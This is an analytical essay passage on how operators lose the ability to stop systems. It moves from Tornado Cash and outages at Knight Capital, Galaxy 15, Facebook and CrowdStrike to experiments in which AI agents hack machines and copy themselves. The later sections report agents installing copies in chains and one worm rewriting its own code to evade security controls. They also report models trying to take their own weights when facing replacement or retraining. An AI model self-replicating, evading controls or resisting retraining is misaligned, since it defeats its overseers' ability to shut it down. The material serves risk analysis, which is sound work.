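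Use fell sharply. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that average weekly transactions on Ethereum dropped by 72 percent, with deposits down from about 1,184 a week to 307. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports that the money coming in fell by 68 percent over the first 30 days. A single theft had supplied about two-thirds of the stolen money that entered in the 60 days before the sanctions, so some of that drop might have happened anyway.

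*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a larger fall, of more than 90 percent within a month on each of three blockchains. It compares this with an average of over 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions. That average can't be right for the whole period, because the paper's own totals come to about 202,000 deposits between the program's launch and June 2025. Even if all of those had come before August 2022, the average would have been at most 1,500 a week. The New York figures fit the totals to within a few percent, so a drop of about 70 percent is the better estimate for Ethereum.

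The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their contents within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that people withdrew large sums at first, but that by the end of 2023 every pool except the largest held more than before the sanctions. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in Cristodaro and colleagues' totals leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, down from a little over 200,000 before the sanctions, which is closer to what Brownworth and colleagues found.

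Lifting the sanctions made little difference at first. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a partial recovery in their abstract, but their charts show none by June 2025, three months later. They attribute this to lost confidence. Fewer users meant less privacy, which gave the remaining users a reason to leave, much as Napster's users had left when its library shrank.

### One builder out of twelve

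Authorities could also press the companies that write transactions into the ledger. On Ethereum, specialized firms called builders choose which transactions go into a block, and 12 of them produced about 79 percent of the blocks in the New York study. For the first year, the sanctions had no visible effect on builders, and the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions rose. On August 17, 2023, the trial court ruled for the Treasury. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had begun leaving these transactions out. From then until early December, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all of the Tornado Cash transactions that the 12 builders processed.

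Ethereum relied on one company, Titan, as a hub, but it could easily do without Titan, so its resistance to censorship seems less fragile than Brownworth and colleagues conclude. Titan built about one block in ten, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user had to wait about two minutes on average for one of Titan's blocks. If the last willing builder had produced only one block in a hundred, the wait would have been 20 minutes. Anyone may become a builder, so the authorities would have to persuade every existing builder and each new one to censor transactions.

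Money doesn't seem to explain why some refused to cooperate, since blocks with Tornado Cash transactions carried fees 15 to 23 percent lower than other blocks. The researchers attribute the refusals to principle, but they note that some firms may have believed the sanctions didn't apply to them. The change after the August ruling supports this second explanation, at least for the firms that changed course.

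### The developers

Governments found it easier to act against the people who wrote Tornado Cash than against the program itself. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions began, and in May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for money laundering. American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Semenov, a Russian, was not in American custody and did not stand trial.

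None of the three could have stopped the pools, even under a court order. The organization that votes on Tornado Cash's optional features had no power over the pools either. When an attacker took over that organization in May 2023, the price of its voting tokens fell by 40 percent before the attacker gave control back, but the attacker couldn't change the pools.

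## Automated systems their own operators could not stop in time

The developers of Tornado Cash deliberately gave up control of its pools. Other organizations have accidentally lost control of systems they owned, although nobody had attacked those systems and the software did not copy itself. These operators knew where their machines were and had the right to switch them off, so they already met most of the five requirements for a shutdown. They lacked time, a working connection to the machines, or a way to stop them without hurting the people who relied on them.

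### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The American securities regulator, the SEC, set out what went wrong in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). (Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.)

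The program, SMARS, took customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg sent these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

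In July 2012, Knight added code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician did not copy it to the last of the eight, and no second technician checked the work. The flag therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. On August 1, the defective Power Peg code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

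Knight's staff could have caught the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. But the account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits or raise an alarm, and its figures became inaccurate when heavy trading made it fall behind.

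The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, the team undid the latest change, which is often a good first response to a software failure, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made Power Peg active on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it.

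By the time SMARS stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. These positions had grown by about $2.5 million a second on average. The account where they appeared had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At that average pace, SMARS would have crossed the limit in the first second. If the loss grew evenly, even stopping SMARS after one minute would have kept the loss to about $10 million.

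Knight already had such a stop for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build one. A 2010 SEC rule also required brokers to block orders that would take them past a preset financial limit, and Knight's own review had concluded that it complied. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. It later paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), which was small compared with its 2012 trading loss.

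### A five-second pause

Two years earlier, an automatic limit had halted a much larger fall. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices dropped 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The main investigation is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading. It focuses on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

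At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

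By 2:45:28 there were almost no buyers left. The price of the E-Mini had just fallen 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) US Senate testimony for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contract trades. The exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this pause applied when a chain of automatic orders would have carried the price beyond a preset range of 6 points in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none. It then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of the day.

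The price stabilized as soon as trading resumed and began to rise shortly afterwards. The pause probably caused the recovery, since the price had fallen 1.7 percent in the 15 seconds before it, though one event can't prove this. No one had to find the cause or stop the sell program first. The program ran until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, but this selling did far less harm once buyers had returned and prices were rising.

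Other automatic pauses made things worse that afternoon. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that people could check why. At about 2:45 many of these systems stopped, and some firms withdrew from the market completely. Sell orders kept arriving, and in some shares they found no real buyers. Many trades went through at a penny a share or less, or at prices as high as $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later canceled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

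The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, but each firm's pause removed one possible buyer and left the sellers in place. This was safe for a single firm but not for many at once. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the market-wide pause that the SEC approved that June as a remedy. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it would halt on every American exchange for five minutes.

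### Galaxy 15

Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS at any moment. The satellite company Intelsat, by contrast, spent most of 2010 trying to switch off Galaxy 15, which relayed television to North America from an orbit 36,000 kilometers up, where a satellite appears to stay at one point in the sky. It stopped responding to ground controllers on April 5. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) reports that Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to make it move or turn off its transmitter, then a stronger signal meant to overload its power system, but neither the commands nor the signal worked.

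The rest of the satellite still worked. Its antennas pointed at the Earth and its solar panels at the Sun, so it kept broadcasting as it drifted east past other companies' satellites. At first Intelsat didn't consider the fault very serious, because customers were still getting their programs and a spare satellite was on its way to take over. But Galaxy 15 could interfere with the satellites it passed. SES, which owned the first satellite in Galaxy 15's path, moved another one alongside it and planned to switch traffic between the two to stay as far from Galaxy 15 as possible.

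Engineers expected the satellite to shut down on its own eventually. The spinning wheels that held it steady would reach their limit, its panels would turn away from the Sun, and its battery would run down. They predicted this for August, but it happened on December 23. Clark (2010) writes in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* that the satellite had passed more than a dozen others by then and that their operators reported no significant disruptions. The Secure World Foundation (2011) does record a brief interruption to a US weather data feed on December 6.

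When Galaxy 15's battery ran out, the unit that received commands reset, "as it was designed to do", according to Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*, and the satellite soon responded to commands again. Intelsat had been unable to order a restart itself because the order had to go through the equipment that had failed. Intelsat later suspected the software in that equipment, according to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, although early reports had blamed a solar storm.

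Intelsat lost control of the same satellite, Galaxy 15, again in August 2022, but this time the transmitter had a timer. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat turns off broadcast payload for wayward Galaxy 15 satellite* cites a company filing that said the satellite would switch off automatically on August 31 if it had received no commands. Intelsat told Via Satellite (2022) that its engineers had shut the transmitter down, while Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) says the timer did. The satellite fell silent within about three weeks, compared with nearly nine months the first time.

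Galaxy 15's timer would turn off the transmitter unless a signal arrived to keep it on, so it could work even with the command link broken. The kill switch in the Xerox worm worked the opposite way, because researchers had to get a stop signal through to every copy. The timer could not stop the satellite from drifting, however, and in 2022 Intelsat again had to coordinate with the operators of satellites in its path.

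### Facebook's network and its repair tools

Switching off when contact is lost can also do harm if many parts of a system lose contact together. On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explains that during routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to check the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network that links its data centers. The command disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

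Facebook also ran servers that other computers on the internet used to find its websites. It had set them to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach a data center. This makes sense when a single location has a bad connection, because users can go through another one. With the backbone down, every location lost contact and withdrew, so nobody could reach the servers even though they were still running.

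The engineers normally reached the data centers over the network that had failed, and many of the tools they would have used to find the fault also depended on it. A separate emergency access network was down too, so Facebook had to send people to the data centers. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that employees were locked out of their offices because the security login depended on Facebook's own systems. Facebook said that security at the data centers, though working as intended, slowed the repair because the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to change even on site.

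Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and turning everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers brought the load back gradually, as they had practiced in drills that switched off a service or an entire region, though they had never practiced losing the backbone.

Facebook considers strong security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is reasonable for an outage, when the services are already off. If the machines had been doing damage while they ran, as Knight's were, the same delay would have done much more harm.

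### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike, the security company that helped disrupt GameOver Zeus, caused one of the largest computer failures on record with its own product. Its Falcon program watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Between software releases, CrowdStrike sends Falcon small files that describe new attack methods. On July 19, 2024, the company released a faulty file at 04:09 Universal Time and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

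Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million computers in those 78 minutes, or about 109,000 a minute on average. Code Red infected 2,000 machines a minute at its peak, and Slammer infected about 75,000 in total. A worm has to search for victims, but CrowdStrike could already send files to every customer's computer that was online. The 8.5 million were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

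The mistake was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made Falcon check 21 pieces of data when Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the 21st. The mismatch had been there since February. Tests missed it because the test files accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never had to read it. The first few files that CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted any value there. Another program, which checked files before their release, was written on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply all 21.

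CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff and then to volunteers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent files about new attacks to everyone at once so that Falcon could respond to them quickly.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later but did not repair those that had already crashed. A machine that kept crashing could not stay online long enough to fetch the corrected file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that someone had to fix each computer by hand unless the organization's administrators could automate the work. The Xerox researchers had faced the same task with 100 crashed Altos.

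Ten days later, the number of Windows computers in contact with CrowdStrike was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. That number includes computers that never crashed, so it doesn't show how many of the 8.5 million were still not working. It also normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week. Still, the cleanup was much faster than Conficker's, because people notice when a computer won't start.

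### What a preset limit can fix

A preset limit works best against fast failures, because it can act before anyone understands the fault. But it has to be tied to something that changes when the system goes wrong. The sell program in the Flash Crash was limited to 9 percent of recent volume, which failed because volume rose as the buyers disappeared. Knight capped the price of its orders, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders behind the accident, which had arrived before the market opened. It also would have let through any number of mistaken orders at ordinary prices. A limit can also be too loose to help. American stock markets already had market-wide circuit breakers in May 2010, and the crash did not trigger any of them.

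When a system's stop control fails along with it, a limit can take over, provided the limit doesn't depend on the same system. The Chicago exchange enforced its pause on its own computers, so the pause worked whatever the traders' programs were doing. Knight's monitoring tool, by contrast, slowed down under the volume of trades it was supposed to reveal. Facebook's emergency network failed along with the main one, even though the two were separate. The only reliable way to find a hidden dependency like this is to switch off the main system and see whether the backup still works.

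A company can limit a central update by releasing it in stages, sending it to a small group first and continuing only if those machines keep running. CrowdStrike adopted this for its attack files after the failure. If it had started with one in a hundred of the computers that crashed, it would still have broken about 85,000, more than Slammer infected. A staged release also catches only the faults that appear while the company waits. Knight installed its new code over several days without trouble because the orders that set off the fault did not arrive until August 1. Waiting also leaves machines unpatched for longer. The US Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia reached its network. Limiting further releases also does not repair machines that a bad update has already disabled.

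Limits do little to reduce the disruption from stopping a system that other people rely on. The exchange's pause caused little disruption because it lasted only five seconds. Disconnecting SMARS, which carried about 1 percent of American share trading, would also have interrupted genuine customers' orders. Knight's managers could have set an automatic limit in advance, but they would still have had to decide how large a loss justified that interruption. Having a replacement reduces the disruption. Intelsat could try to shut Galaxy 15 down partly because it had a spare satellite for its customers. An organization with no spare, such as a business that runs on a single AI service, has more reason to leave a faulty system on and hope that someone finds the problem.

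## Experiments in which AI models copied themselves

SMARS and Galaxy 15 could not copy themselves, so nobody had to search for extra copies. An AI agent may be able to copy itself by getting onto another machine, putting a model's weights there, installing the software that runs them, and starting a new agent with its own instructions. Several groups have tested this since late 2024, with success rates ranging from 0 to 90 percent.

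Those rates aren't comparable, because some tests were much easier than others. In some, the agent already had access to the place where the copy would run, while in others it had to break in. Some agents copied their own weights and some copied a different model's. In every case the researchers told the agent what to do, so the results show what models can do when asked, not what they would do unprompted.

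### Copying with access already granted

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves. They had told an agent running on each model to do so, and they counted an attempt as successful if a separate copy ended up running. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in 50 percent of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90 percent. (The number in such names is usually the model's size in billions of weights.)

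The agents did not have to get past anyone's security. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary from a few weeks later, describes the copies as running on a separate filesystem and finds gaps in the statistics. Setting up a model on a computer you already control is routine work for an administrator. The result mattered mainly because both models were weaker than the best of the time and anyone could download them. In 2025 the Fudan group tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves, including one with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on similar tasks and rated the risk as minimal.

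The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, instead tested the steps of self-replication separately. Its RepliBench benchmark (2025) has 20 kinds of task in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20.

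That score counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7 percent of attempts would pass about half the time. The tasks were also tested separately, whereas an agent making a real copy has to complete every step in a row. If it had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time.

Both sets of results are now out of date. The models are several generations old, and since 2026 researchers have tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a machine to starting a copy that can break into the next one.

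### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues ran their tests at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. For most runs, they set up two isolated environments on one server, one containing the agent and the other a small web application with a single planted flaw. In the prompt, they gave the agent the application's address and told it to break in, find login details, and install a complete working copy of a model and its agent software. They tried 22 versions of the prompt, some presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test. The agent did not need anyone's approval to run commands. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

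| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
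| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues gave the Claude and GPT agents the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to copy, because those agents run on hosted models and can't reach their own weights. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, the new copy was a Qwen model, which would have had Qwen's 19 percent chance of making the next copy rather than Claude's 81 percent. The researchers included the hosted models to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up.

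The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. Air and colleagues conclude that it already matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded 33 percent of the time. But with so few runs, either model's true rate could be between a little over 20 percent and nearly 50 percent. The tasks also differed. GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session and install a model of about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B installed a smaller one and could hand the installation to a second agent. The result shows that a small model can copy itself, but it's weak evidence that Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 are equally capable.

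Most of the improvement in the Claude models was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in only 2. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in most runs, but few of its copies responded. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could usually complete every step. So the obstacles for Opus 4 were moving a large file and getting unfamiliar software to run, and they lasted about nine months.

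Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and the researchers could get around the refusals by describing the task differently. Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing. But GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its success rate across all runs, 15 percent, is a better measure of how often it completed the task when given these prompts.

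### Copies of copies

A single copy is no harder to shut down than any other program. To test whether the copying could continue, Air and colleagues saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and directed it at a second target with a different flaw. It produced another working copy in 9 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, and a third round succeeded in 6 percent.

If each copy had only one try, all three rounds would succeed about one time in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). But a real agent could keep trying. At 19 percent per attempt, a copy that makes six attempts before somebody removes it leaves more than one successor on average. That is above the threshold in the epidemic equation, so an outbreak would grow as long as there were enough suitable machines to attack.

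The researchers also ran a chain without saving and restarting anything. They rented four machines from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and prompted Qwen3.6-27B once, on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed itself there and passed on the prompt, and each new copy did the same to the next machine. The last machine had a working copy after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, compared with less than nine seconds for the Slammer worm.

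No person intervened during those hours, but the researchers had made one step easy by giving each machine the next one's address in advance. Air and colleagues acknowledge that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory, and they didn't test this step. They describe only one such chain, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

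Outside experts objected to the test environments. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many of them to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues had acknowledged much of this in their paper, noting that their targets had no firewall for web traffic and no intrusion detection, and that real web applications rarely contain login details for the whole machine. They argue that AI models' hacking skills are improving separately and that their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. This addresses the objection that the targets were easy to break into, but not the one about monitoring, which could also catch the copying.

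Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports the related objection that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. The largest model in the Palisade tests was 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are normal where people work with AI. In some runs, mostly with Opus 4.6, the agent noticed that the Qwen model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded it from there instead of moving the file between the two machines, although nobody had suggested this.

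### A worm that plans each attack

Palisade's researchers picked their agents' targets, one at a time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of an agent that chose its own. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices, and released one agent into it for seven days. The agent's task was to take over as many machines as possible without human help, and it had no advance information about the network's layout or flaws. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

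On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 percent) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper's introduction gives the second percentage correctly but puts the first at 73.8 percent, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws instead of the 33 machines. In the longest line of descent, a copy was seven generations removed from the original.

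The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and the researchers did not retrain the model. Models of this size tend to repeat failed attacks and lose track of passwords they have found. To compensate, Guan and colleagues built elaborate software around the model that divided the work into stages, checked that each had succeeded before starting the next, recorded failures and supplied reference material when it was relevant. The result therefore depends on that software as much as on the model. The researchers have restricted access to the software, so an attacker would have to build something similar.

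Copies in this experiment were also less complete than in Palisade's. Most small devices can't run a large model, so on a machine without a GPU the worm installed only its agent software and sent prompts to a model running on a machine that had one. At first, the model ran on machines outside the simulated network. As the worm took over machines with GPUs, it ran the model on those.

Guan and colleagues argue that this arrangement has no single point of failure, because if one GPU machine goes offline, the copies send their requests to another. They also write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm, but that can't be true of every subset. If defenders disconnected all the machines that ran the model, the remaining copies would have no model to plan with. The GPU machines are hubs, like the best-connected nodes in the simulated networks of Albert and colleagues,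 and they are far fewer than the infected devices. Defenders would still need to find all of them, including any outside their own network.

### Why one patch doesn't stop it

Code Red and Slammer each relied on one flaw, so a machine with the right patch was safe from them. Other worms could use several flaws, but their creators had to choose them in advance, so defenders could read the worm's code, list the flaws and fix them. Guan and colleagues' worm examines each machine, works out a way in, and tries another if that fails, so defenders can't get a list of flaws from its code.

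If a company's 30 vulnerable machines all have the same flaw, one patch protects all of them. If each has a different flaw, a patch protects one machine, plus any that the worm could have reached only through it. Some of the weaknesses in the simulated network were mistakes in how someone had set up a machine, which no software update corrects. The copies also shared the passwords they found, so a machine with no flaw of its own could be open to a worm that had stolen its password elsewhere.

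A patch for Slammer's one flaw could bring β in the epidemic equation close to zero. A single patch lowers β much less against a worm with many ways in, because it protects only the machines that have no other weakness. Cleaning a machine also helps less if the worm can return by a different route. But such a worm still needs some way in, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review that covers the experiment, notes that patching, dividing up the network, isolating machines and canceling stolen passwords would all still block its path.

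The worm also used three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, by reading security notices, which describe flaws so that people can protect themselves. A worm that can turn a notice into a working attack within days would leave computer owners much less time than the two months they had before WannaCry, but three cases are too few to show how reliably it could do so.

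### What the simulated network left out

Each of the 33 machines had at least one planted flaw, and none had software to detect or block attacks. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this "density is artificial", since a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. They tested whether the worm could reason about realistic flaws, not whether it could find rare targets or avoid notice. They defend the design by arguing that outdated software and careless settings remain common in real companies.

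That seems reasonable for the individual flaws, but the figure of 20.4 machines depends heavily on how many flaws there were. The worm grew from one copy to about 21 over the week, which takes between four and five doublings, or one roughly every day and a half if the growth was steady. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, there would have been three machines it could infect instead of 33, and it would have spent much of its time on machines it couldn't enter. An administrator watching the network might have noticed the failed attempts. The researchers had also deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so the review is right to call the experiment stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

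Several times, the agent responded to a failed attack by changing its own code, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine it was using. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rely on any safeguard within the agent's reach, so they enforced the limits from outside the virtual machines. A program that rewrites itself could also lose the ability to recognize a stop signal like the one at Xerox, without anyone planning it.

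### Models on television boxes

The GPU requirement limits where a model can copy itself. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether cheap household devices would do instead. The two researchers, who work at Anthropic, bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion weights, Google's Gemma 4, among them. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second. (A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one.)

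At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account on a Chinese business news site, the researchers set up the boxes by hand, and no agent put the model there. The experiment shows that a group of such devices can run a model too big for any one of them.

The same account gives the researchers' estimates for a botnet the size of Kimwolf at its peak, when it had infected more than two million devices, most of them cheap boxes and routers. In groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model and together produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as many as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips could. At the measured rate of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be nearer 52,000. On either figure, two million hijacked devices would give an attacker about as much computing power as a few racks in a data center,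 but nobody could switch them all off at once.

A separate experiment tested whether a model could get software running on an unfamiliar device, the step at which ordinary malware usually fails. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. When each new agent received notes on what earlier ones had tried, the success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent without any retraining, 华尔街见闻 reports. A population of copies could improve by passing along such notes, unlike Code Red's copies, which didn't learn from one another's failures. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, apparently because it couldn't come up with useful questions.

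### Eight emulated devices

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, Zhou and Freeman used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network with no internet access. They put an agent on one machine and told it to spread. Spreading to a device counted as a success only if the agent got onto it, installed a model, checked that the model worked and started the next agent from there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the full cycle.

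The devices had a port, or network entry point, that accepted commands without a login, so the agent didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman say this makes the result an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. GLM-5.2 was also too big for the devices and ran on a separate server (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). It installed Llama 3.1-8B, a far less capable model, on each device. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread, because the installed models weren't doing the planning.

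According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, denied that the models had replicated themselves, hacked anything or shown any agency, and accused the researchers of arranging the tests to succeed. The machine learning researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register raised similar objections. Kurtzer is right about the hacking, since the devices had no protections to bypass. He is also right about self-replication in the strict sense, because GLM-5.2 did not install a copy of itself. His point about agency is harder to defend. The researchers set the goal and prepared the conditions, but the agent then worked through a long series of steps on its own, which the smaller models couldn't do.

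Zhou and Freeman themselves described the tests as simplified and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026). Their warning is based on a projection. Models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, and they consider small models that spread by themselves possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate.

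Even if the projection is right, a model that matches GLM-5.2 on this test would still have to run on the devices it infects and deal with devices that require a login. A model with 26 billion weights needed 15 television boxes, so each new copy of that size would require 15 more. If planning and carrying out one round of copying takes 100,000 tokens, the round would last about three days at 0.39 tokens a second. Zhou and Freeman also expect such a program to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

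A smaller model would run faster but make more mistakes. Saxton ran the one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on the small computer that controls his house lights. That computer has 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as one of the television boxes. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

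### Whether a model would try

Tests that tell an agent to spread can't show whether it would do so unprompted. Other researchers have studied this, and Air and colleagues review their findings. In one 2025 study, over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster of computers and came under pressure in their work. Some models have tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their developers planned to replace them. After researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests, it tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group.

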